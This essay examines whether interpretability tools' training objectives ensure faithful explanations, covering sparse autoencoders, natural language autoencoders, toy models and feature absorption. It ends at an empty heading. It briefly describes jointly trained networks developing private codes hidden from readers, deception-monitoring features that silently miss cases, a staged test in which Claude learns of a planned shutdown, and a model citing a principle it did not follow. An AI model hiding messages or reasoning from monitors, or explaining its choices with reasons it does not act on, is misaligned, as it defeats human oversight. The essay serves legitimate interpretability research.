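# When training objectives are claimed to guarantee faithful explanations

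## What a faithful explanation is

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. Developers choose how to train a large language model, but they do not write the procedure it learns to follow, and nobody can read that procedure directly from the billions of numbers that training produces. Researchers have therefore built tools that turn parts of it into something people can understand, such as a diagram of interacting concepts or a paragraph of plain English.

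Many of these tools are themselves trained. Some are networks trained to reconstruct another network's internal numbers from a few readable parts, and others are trained to describe those numbers in words. People often conclude that a tool's explanations must be faithful because the tool scored well on a training objective that supposedly enforces faithfulness. This inference, the argument from the objective, rests on four premises, the last of which is that whatever property the objective secures amounts to faithfulness. Judging that premise requires a definition of faithfulness and some terms for describing the inside of a model.

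### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates these lists one layer at a time. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every possible next token.

In a transformer, the design behind today's main language models, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token to another. The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token separately, with the same calculation at every position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe how each part adds its result to the activation instead of overwriting it. Leaving out some rescaling, the activation after layer $\ell$ is the starting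 list plus everything the layers have added so far:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

This is convenient for researchers, who can study the contribution of one part at a time.

The individual units inside an MLP, its neurons, would make good building blocks for an explanation if each stood for one concept, but a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a unit of a trained dictionary, that they take to stand for one concept. The further an activation points in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more features than its activations have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.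 Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, since mixed neurons can also arise in networks that have room for one feature per neuron.

Training adjusts a network to improve a score called the training objective. The score is called a loss if training lowers it and a reward if training raises it. When a language model learns from ordinary text, the loss measures how poorly it predicts the next token. A reward might be a point for each correct answer. Objectives can have several terms, and those of interpretability tools often include a sparsity penalty, which increases the loss based on the number of active features or the size of their activations. This trains the tool to be sparse, meaning that few features are active at a time, which keeps the explanation short enough to read.

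A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. An intervention is a change to a model's input or internal state to see the effect, such as deleting a word or setting a feature to zero.

### Faithfulness and its neighbours

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on natural language processing, call an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A faithful explanation, in other words, correctly states what the model represents or how it reaches its output. It need not make the model look good. If a model diagnoses heart disease from the patient's postcode, an explanation that cites the postcode is faithful, however bad the medicine. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) draws the same line: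 faithfulness concerns what the model computes, and whether the model is right about the world is a separate matter. (Research on hallucination uses the word differently. There, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a "faithful" output is one that sticks to what the user supplied.)

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions from explanations written by humans. Training makes its output more like the human explanations, so it may read very well, but the training does not depend on how the model reached its decisions. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it. They argue that human ratings cannot measure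 faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking faithfulness directly requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what the model computes, which usually exists only for models that researchers build for the purpose.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input as the supposed grounds for each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation, and they make better decisions, although every explanation is false. The same highlights would not help an engineer repair the model. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) want researchers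 to measure whether explanations help people act well, but they treat this as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it.

Faithfulness is hardest to distinguish from usefulness for prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They had 18 language models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models, acting as observers, then predicted each model's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without the explanation. The observers made 11 to 37% fewer errors with the explanations than without them, but 5 to 15% of explanations misled all five observers.

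This is evidence that the explanations carry information about behaviour. But Mayne and colleagues also ran a control that replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the leading models in each family, the gap closed by 28 to 33% with the other model's explanation and by 30 to 36% with the model's own. The researchers see the difference as a sign of self-knowledge, and it may well be. Still, most of the predictive value remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the workings being explained. An explanation can therefore help predict a model's behaviour without reporting how the model reached its output.

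In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg were already wary of assuming that an explanation is faithful because it is part of a model's design. Some researchers had treated attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, as built-in explanations, but later experiments cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone proves it, and that models said to have it must face the same tests as any other. They also think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation simplifies and will be wrong on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which model and task, and on which inputs.

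The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, so researchers use proxies. Suppose a classifier labels "a dull, tedious film" as a negative review, either adjective would be enough on its own, and the explanation highlights only "dull". One common measure keeps the highlighted word and deletes the rest. The label stays negative, so the explanation looks faithful. Another measure deletes only the highlighted word. The label still stays negative because of "tedious", so the explanation looks unfaithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures, and a third, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It concludes that the general definition is incomplete, because someone has to specify what an explanation claims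 about the model before anyone can test it.

### Matching outputs, matching workings

One large ambiguity is whether a faithful explanation must match only the model's outputs or also how the model computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the first kind of match behavioural faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful over a given range of inputs to the extent that the activations it implies at every layer closely match the model's actual activations.

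Both senses are in use, which is a reason to read claims of faithfulness with care. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, counts an interpretation as faithful if its outputs match those of the mechanism it describes to within a set error, and notes that a mechanism can have more than one such interpretation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and these activations respond to interventions as real representations should, the explanation is almost certainly right about the mechanism. That seems right for the order of events across layers, but it is less clear for what happens within a layer, because different computations can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a small network to imitate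 a single layer and found that the network contained a unit with no counterpart in the original.

### Four things an explanation may be about

Suppose a model receives a patient's record and answers that the patient has heart disease. Someone who asks "Why?" could be asking for at least four things.

An explanation could be about what an activation contains, for example that the numbers at some layer encode the patient's age. But information can be present in an activation without affecting what the model does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed grammatical information from the activations of the language model BERT and its predictions hardly suffered. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore set three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property,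 the model must use that information, and it must be possible to mislead the model in a predictable way by planting the information where it does not belong. The data may also leave it unclear which property the activation represents. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a set of sentences in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that responds to them could mean "doctor" or "male", and nothing in the set would let us tell which.

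The question could instead be about how a layer computes, for example how an MLP combines age with the type of chest pain. Olah considers the move from explaining representations to explaining computations radical, and says the field, himself included, made it without noticing. A description of what an activation contains may be awkward for following the computation, but it won't mislead as long as it accounts for the activation in understandable terms. A description of a computation, however, can use a different mechanism from the layer's and still give nearly the right results on familiar inputs, then go wrong on unfamiliar ones.

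The question could also be which steps led to the answer. The model might have reached the same answer whatever it wrote in its chain of thought, even though the chain looks like a record of those steps. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies driving models that write out their reasoning before they act, sets the strict standard that the written steps must be causal links between what the model observes and what it does.

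Finally, someone may want to know which factors changed the decision, such as whether the answer would have been different for a younger patient. Shanklin and colleagues explain that lenders in the United States must by law answer a question of this kind when they refuse a loan, by telling the applicant the principal reasons. An explanation that cites a principle can still be wrong about which factors mattered. In one dilemma posed by Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle.

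### Two sorting programs

Being right about one of these things does not settle the others, and ordinary software shows why. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* uses sorting as a stock case of different algorithms that perform the same function, and Olah uses it to make the point about interpretability. Take two programs that put numbers in order. Insertion sort goes through the list and slots each number into its place among those before it. Merge sort sorts the two halves of the list separately and then merges them. Given the list 4, 2, 3, 1, their memories change as follows:

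| Moment | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| After the first change | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| After the second change | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| End | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

After the first change, "the first two numbers are now in order" correctly describes the memory of both merge sort and insertion sort, but it does not reveal what either program will do next. "If the 1 had been a 5, the output would have started with 2" correctly states which factor matters, again for both programs. "It sorts each half and then merges them" is true of merge sort and false of insertion sort, but no one could discover the mistake by testing insertion sort's output.

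The mistake still matters, because anyone who believed the wrong explanation would badly misjudge how long the program takes. To sort a million numbers in random order, merge sort needs roughly 20 million comparisons and insertion sort needs roughly 250 billion. The example also counts against an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found underlying much of the research on faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

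Comparing the intermediate states of two programs helps show whether they use the same algorithm, if the comparisons are frequent enough. Olah remarks that two sorting algorithms whose memories had to match after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm. How finely to divide the steps is partly a matter of choice, and *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) describes cases in which reasonable people disagree about whether two programs implement the same algorithm. Reasonable people agree that insertion sort and merge sort are different algorithms, but someone who compared their memories only at the start, after the first change and at the end would find no difference.

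## The argument from the objective, premise by premise

Someone who had checked insertion sort's memory at only those three moments might defend the description "it sorts each half and then merges them" by pointing out that it fitted every time. The argument from the objective relies on the same reasoning, that a tool's explanations must be faithful because they matched the model on everything that training measured. It has four premises.

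1. Training reached a good score.
2. A good score means that a certain property holds, such as accurate reconstruction.
3. The property also holds on the inputs where people use the explanation.
4. Whatever has the property is faithful.

If all four premises are true, the explanation is faithful, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The argument is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. Suppose a tool reproduces a model's internal numbers on millions of inputs, using only a handful of readable parts each time. It would be an odd coincidence if those parts had nothing to do with the model. People trust a short physical theory that predicts many observations for much the same reason. The case is stronger still for tools that imitate a model one layer at a time. They have to match the model's real activations after every step, so Olah's remark about sorting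 algorithms applies to them.

The argument is attractive partly because explanations usually cannot be checked against the truth. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes two models trained together, one that turns an activation into text and another that turns the text back into an activation. Anthropic explains that it cannot check the text directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes, so it uses a substitute: "We consider an explanation to be good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction."

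This needs no labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the technical paper behind the announcement, contrast it with methods that learn from labelled examples. Those methods can train only on data where researchers already know something about what the activations contain, which is a narrow range. Every explanation also gets a score. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, sees the appeal for oversight in a method that seems to check itself, with no human in the loop and a number attached to each explanation. And it scales, at least in human labour. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer to test explanations by intervention, but they concede that this takes a great deal of human effort for each prompt. (Computing costs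 are another matter. Anthropic says its method is too expensive to run on every token of a long transcript.)

None of these researchers claims that a good score guarantees faithfulness. Anthropic warns in the same announcement that the explanations can be wrong, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. But according to Dingeto, the score is still the main criterion that users of these tools apply. It is mostly readers who infer faithfulness from the score.

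### A model that computes 2a + 3b

A very small model is enough to show where the argument can go wrong. It takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $2a + 3b$. Researchers who do not know this train a tool to explain it with a rule of the form $pa + qb$. Their objective is the average squared error plus a sparsity penalty, which charges an amount $\lambda$ for each term in the rule:

$$L(p,q) = \mathbb{E}\left[(2a + 3b - pa - qb)^2\right] + \lambda \times (\text{number of terms})$$

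In every training case, $a$ happens to equal $b$, so the model's output is always $5a$ and any rule whose coefficients add up to 5 has zero error.

| Rule | Error in training | Loss | Output at a = 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + 3b (the truth) | 0 | 2λ | 2 |
| 5a | 0 | λ | 5 |
| 5b | 0 | λ | 0 |
| 2.5a + 2.5b | 0 | 2λ | 2.5 |

The true explanation scores worse than "5a", which fits equally well with one fewer term. "5b" scores the same as "5a", so two runs of the same training could produce explanations that contradict each other about which input matters, both with the best possible score.

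A different penalty does not help. If the researchers penalize the size of the coefficients, $|p| + |q|$, all four rules have a penalty of 5 and the choice between them is arbitrary. If they penalize the squares, $p^2 + q^2$, then "2.5a + 2.5b" has the lowest penalty, 12.5, compared with 13 for the true rule. The problem is that the data contain nothing that separates the effect of $a$ from the effect of $b$. The same problem arises in Lee and colleagues' example of a translation model that sees only male doctors.

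### Leftover error

The error is zero in the example, but real tools usually leave some, which is the standard objection to the first premise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, where 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Their tools reach 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variance is missing, and one cannot tell from the score whether the missing part is unimportant or is what an auditor is looking for. More training helps, but slowly. The fraction grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor.

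An explanation can be seriously wrong even when its average error is tiny. Suppose $a$ takes each whole number from 0 to 10 equally often and $b = a$, except that one training case in a thousand has $a = 1$, $b = 0$. On that case "5a" is off by 3, but because such cases are rare, this adds only 0.009 to the average squared error. The variance of the output is about 250, so "5a" explains 99.996% of it. It also has a lower loss than the true rule whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.009.

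### A score from a partner

A score meant to measure an explanation can instead measure how well two networks work together. Suppose one network writes the tool's rule as text, a second reads it and predicts the model's output, and the two are trained together. The first could write "7a" while the second learns to treat every 7 as a 5, which would make both the predictions and the score perfect. A person who reads "7a" normally gets 7 for $a = b = 1$, where the model gives 5. The second premise fails here because the intended property was that the text, read normally, predicts the output.

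Dingeto produced such private codes in small experiments on texts built from fixed story and marketplace templates, so the true facts of each text were known. In all five runs of standard training, the explaining network and its partner came to use some wording that was false but that the reconstruction relied on. Dingeto tested this by changing one claim at a time and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. In the parts of the template that carried codes, it got worse in 53 to 89% of cases. With a replacement partner that had never seen the explaining network's output, the figure was only 8 to 23%. The reconstruction still relied on true claims after the swap, so the replacement was probably not just worse at reconstruction in general.

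Joint training inherently carries this risk, but it is less clear how often the problem occurs in large systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guard against it by starting both models on ordinary summaries written by Claude and penalising drift from that style. Šekrst and Geld report that Fraser-Taliente's team found little evidence of hidden codes when it paraphrased the explanations to look for them.

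A score can also mislead when no partner is involved. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a small classifier alongside a language model to try to keep 512 chosen words readable from the model's activations. Each word was rare, so the classifier could reach a low loss by always answering "absent", which it did. A fresh probe could read none of the words from the activations.

### Inputs unlike the training data

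The explanation "5a" fails on $a = 1$, $b = 0$, where it predicts 5 and the model gives 2, even though it was exactly right on every case covered in training. The third premise is that this success carries over to the cases people ask about later.

People often want explanations for unusual inputs, not just ordinary ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train on text similar to language models' pretraining data. Anthropic has since applied the tool to staged safety tests, including one in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down. The explanations may well remain faithful in such scenarios, but a training score cannot show that they do.

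Interventions raise the same difficulty less obviously. Someone who believes "5a" will conclude that $b$ has no effect and can safely be set to zero. When $a = b = 1$, setting $b$ to zero lowers the model's output from 5 to 2. It also breaks the link between $a$ and $b$ that held throughout training, so the explanation is now applied to a kind of input it never had to fit. Steering or repairing a model usually involves changing one thing while holding the rest fixed, which often produces combinations that are absent from natural data.

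### Several accounts with the same property

Suppose the researchers fix all this and find the rule $2a + 3b$, which matches the model on every possible input. The rule is faithful as a statement of how the output depends on the inputs, but it may not be faithful as a statement of how the model computes the output. The model might double $a$, triple $b$ and add the results, or it might add $a$ and $b$, double the sum and add $b$ once more. As with the two sorting programs, no test of outputs could tell these methods apart.

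Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence singles out one value for it. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the term to explanations and find that the usual standards did not single one out in experiments on small trained networks. Many circuits, meaning subsets of a network's parts, reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and any one circuit had several valid interpretations. Incompatible explanations met even the field's strict causal standards.

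Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about explanations in words. They imagine describing an activation with a list of words that trigger it, such as "sorry", and a claim that the model is choosing a gentler way to break bad news. A second network may need only the list to reconstruct the activation, so the claim, which is the explanatory part, could be false without lowering the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

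Some experimental evidence supports this distinction between picking out an activation and describing it. Chalnev independently developed a method close to Anthropic's. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that simple probes classified the same activations better than the explanations did. Chalnev thought the retrieval result mostly confirmed that the round trip works, and did not show that the descriptions were good.

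### When the argument succeeds

Despite these objections, the argument can sometimes be repaired. In the 2a + 3b example, it becomes sound with two changes to the set-up and a stricter standard.

The researchers add the case $a = 1$, $b = 0$ to a training set that already contains $a = b = 1$. They allow only rules of the form $pa + qb$ and require zero error. The new case requires $p = 2$, and the old one requires $p + q = 5$, so $q = 3$. The only rule that fits both cases is $2a + 3b$, which is the true rule.

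All of these conditions are needed. Without the restriction to linear rules, "$2a + 3b^2$" also fits both cases perfectly, but gives 14 instead of 8 when $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. If the researchers tolerate a little error, "2.1a + 2.9b" becomes acceptable again. And if they trade error off against a large enough sparsity penalty, "5a" can be selected again.

The general conditions for a training objective to guarantee faithful explanations are that the true account is among the candidates, the data distinguish between the candidates, training reaches the optimum, and no other term in the objective favours a wrong candidate.

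If the model really computed $2a + 3b + ab$, no linear rule could be right, however good the training. Varied data would at least reveal this, because some error would always remain.

There are now theorems about telling candidates apart for sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few active features. A result in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires at least as many data points as features, just as finding two unknown coefficients requires two cases. The cases also have to differ in the right way, since $a = b = 1$ and $a = b = 2$ give the same information about the coefficients. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that two separately trained autoencoders will nearly agree if their error is low, the data are dense enough, and features that are active together are sufficiently distinct. They also require that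 no two features always occur together, a condition that $a = b$ violates. Recovering the features is easiest when they hardly ever overlap. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are then fully and uniquely recoverable if the autoencoder is large enough. In the example, this would mean seeing $a$ alone and $b$ alone, so that the outputs, 2 and 3, are the coefficients themselves.

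Training may also fail to reach the optimum. Nelson and colleagues generated artificial data from a known set of features and trained an improved autoencoder on it several times. The features activated in different runs overlapped by 0.997 on a scale from 0 to 1. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the overlap was only 0.375, although this design had the lowest reconstruction error of those they tried. They suspect that the remaining obstacle is optimisation. They note that if two runs disagree, at least one has not found the true features, but that runs may also agree because they share a mistake. For example, if the penalty for using $b$ were slightly higher than the one for using $a$, every run would agree on "5a".

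Olah's small network shows how an extra term can favour a wrong candidate. The layer it imitated only computed absolute values, but the training data repeated one example in which three inputs were active together. The network could use one unit instead of three for that example, which lowered the sparsity penalty. The spurious unit appeared only with both the repetition and the penalty.

Olah largely removed it by adding a term to the objective that penalizes the imitator when its output responds differently from the layer's to small changes in the input. The same idea would help the researchers in the example even if $a$ always equalled $b$ in the data. Raising $a$ alone by 1 raises the model's output by 2, whereas "5a" predicts a rise of 5. If the researchers can change one input at a time, measuring the responses supplies the variation that the data lack.

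Interventions on the model's internal parts can do the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A common test of a circuit sets everything outside it to zero and checks whether the output is still right. "A alone", "B alone" and "both" all pass. Preferring the smallest explanation makes matters worse, since it discards "both", the only complete account, and leaves the other two tied. But if we force A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, and "B alone" wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way.

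### Guaranteeing, encouraging, permitting

Much of the confusion about training objectives comes from conflating three claims of different strength. An objective guarantees faithfulness if every explanation that reaches the required score is faithful. It encourages faithfulness if faithful explanations tend to score better than unfaithful ones, so that training pushes towards them, though an unfaithful one may still score highest. It permits faithfulness if a faithful explanation can score as well as any other, but being faithful doesn't raise its score.

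With $a = b$ throughout and no penalty, the error term permits the true rule, $2a + 3b$, along with infinitely many others. Adding one case in a thousand with $a = 1$, $b = 0$ makes the error term encourage the true rule, because "5a" now has a slightly larger error. A score of 99.996% still does not guarantee that a rule is true, but zero error does if the cases are varied and the rules are linear. The original objective, which penalizes each term, does not even permit the true rule in this sense, since the true rule scores worse than "5a".

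Researchers can measure how much an objective encourages true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from their explanations. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which suggests that their objective favours truth to some extent, though the trend was noisy. If that pressure were strong, false claims should become rarer during training, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the rate of false claims stayed flat.

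Researchers who train models to explain their own answers sometimes say openly that they aim to encourage faithfulness rather than guarantee it. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) labels its training examples "pseudo-faithful" because truly faithful explanations are not available to copy. The examples are explanations that are more likely to pass a test of faithfulness than those the model would otherwise give.

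A system's design can also guarantee one claim about its explanations while its training only encourages another. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that probes, sparse features and chains of thought explain a model that never learned to make those explanations valid accounts of how it works. They train a language model that routes its predictions through named concepts. Its design lets them split the score for each possible next token exactly into contributions, most of them from concepts, and the split is exact however well or badly training goes. How accurately a concept's name describes its contribution does depend on training, and Madsen and colleagues report that this accuracy improves as they use more computing power.

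## Rebuilding activations: sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are probably the best-studied tools whose explanations people trust because of a training objective. An SAE turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its number. If $f_i(x)$ is the number for feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction, the rebuilt activation is, leaving out a constant,

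$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The directions together make up the SAE's dictionary, which can contain more than a hundred thousand of them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe SAEs that they trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and give the standard loss. Since the numbers are never negative, it comes to

$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

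The first term is the squared reconstruction error. When it is low, the active directions add up to nearly the original activation, at least on text like the training text. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which keeps the total strength of the features low and tends to leave only a few of them active. Developers fix the length of every direction at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the numbers smaller. Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a cap on how many features can be active. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ largest numbers for each token and sets the rest to zero.

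Neither term refers to the features that the model uses, so concluding that an SAE has found those features takes an inference. He and colleagues make this inference in passing when they write that accurate reconstruction means the SAE's features "must also be present in the input activations". Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, call it a fundamental premise of SAEs that training for reconstruction and sparsity together yields the model's true features. The reasoning is that when only a few features are active, a feature with the wrong direction should noticeably damage the reconstruction.

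Whether the inference works depends on what "present" means. If it means only that these directions add up to the activation, low error is enough. But people usually mean that the directions are the units in which the model stores information, and that a feature is active whenever the model represents its concept. Low error doesn't establish this stronger claim, because different sets of directions can add up to the same activation.

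### When a merged feature scores better

Suppose a model has two true features, "bird" and "penguin", with perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length one. Penguins are birds, so $v$ is present only when $u$ is. In 30% of cases both are present at strength 1, in another 30% only $u$ is, and in the remaining 40% neither is. The true dictionary contains $u$ and $v$. An alternative dictionary keeps $u$ but replaces $v$ with a merged feature of length one pointing along $u + v$. Since $u + v$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, the merged feature has to be active at about 1.41 to rebuild it.

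| Activation | Share of cases | True dictionary | Total strength | Merged dictionary | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u + v | 30% | u at 1, v at 1 | 2 | merged at 1.41 | 1.41 |
| u | 30% | u at 1 | 1 | u at 1 | 1 |
| zero | 40% | nothing active | 0 | nothing active | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.90 | | 0.72 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, so the objective favors the one with the lower penalty, which is the wrong, merged dictionary. It would still have the lower penalty, 0.60 against 0.90, if the penalty counted active features instead of adding up their strengths. Better training would not help either, because no dictionary that rebuilds these activations perfectly can have a lower penalty than the merged one. When directions of length one add up to an activation, their total strength is at least the activation's length, and the merged dictionary never uses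 more than that.

The merged dictionary is partly right, since "bird" and "penguin" are both present whenever the merged feature is active. But the other feature, whose direction is exactly $u$, is misleading. Anyone who looked at the examples that activate it would label it "bird", yet it never activates on penguins, which are half of all the birds.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. They trained an SAE on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature did not activate wherever the specific one was active, and the specific one's direction became a mixture of the two. They also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

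They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One SAE feature appeared to detect tokens that start with S, but it was inactive on the token "short". Another feature, which responded to variants of the word "short", supplied that information instead. The "starts with S" component of its direction was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Zeroing this feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from it, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S even though the feature that appeared to detect this was inactive.

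Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it only counts cases where a single other feature clearly takes over. This matters most when monitoring a model for deception with a "deception" feature, because the feature could fail to activate on particular kinds of deception without any sign that it had missed them.

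### Too few active features

Capping the number of active features can make matters worse. With a cap of one, the true dictionary cannot rebuild $u + v$ because it has to leave out one of the two directions. Its average squared error is 0.3, while the merged dictionary's is still zero. With a cap of two, both dictionaries have zero error, so the objective does not favor either one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that the problem also arises when features do not always occur together. They generated activations from 50 known features, with random correlations between them and 11 active on average. An SAE limited to 11 active features found the true ones exactly. When the limit was 5, the SAE mixed correlated features together, and its squared error was 2.73. An SAE that the researchers built by hand from the true features had a higher error, 4.88, under the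 same limit. They prove that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary is not a local optimum, so training that starts there will move away from it. A limit that is too high also causes mixing, although many features stay correct.

This undermines a common way of comparing SAEs, by how well they reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity. If the level is too low, a mixed dictionary will score better than a perfect one.

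Nobody knows the right number of active features for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average similarity between the dictionary's directions as an indirect sign, since it rises when the directions share components. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once the number of active features fell below about 200. Individual features also predicted labelled concepts best at around that number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features. The measure is better at ruling out numbers that are too low than at finding the right one, because the average similarity can be nearly flat over a wide range.

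### Different seeds, different features

If the objective singled out the model's features, training an SAE twice should give roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting values. They paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other. They counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions, both for the directions that rebuild the activation and for those that detect the feature.

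For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. For SAEs with 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. After nine of these smaller runs, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had appeared in no other run. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words.

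SAEs with the standard penalty disagreed less than TopK SAEs. Longer training also reduced disagreement, but larger dictionaries increased it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

That conclusion leaves room for two quite different situations. The unshared features could be noise, or they could be different descriptions of the same thing. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features came back in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with an average of about 75%. (This is not directly comparable with the figures from Paulo and Belrose, who used other models and a stricter definition of a match.)

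Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to be superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

But the unstable features were not just noise, because as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, even though the individual directions changed. Similarly, two maps of a city can have grids at different angles and still locate every building correctly, and neither grid is part of the city. If the same is true here, two SAEs with different features can both accurately describe what the activations contain, and the only error would be to claim that either set of features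 is the model's own.

As Nelson and colleagues pointed out, runs can share a mistake, so a result that is stable across runs can still be false. In the example of birds and penguins, every run that reached the optimum would produce the merged feature.

### Random models and random dictionaries

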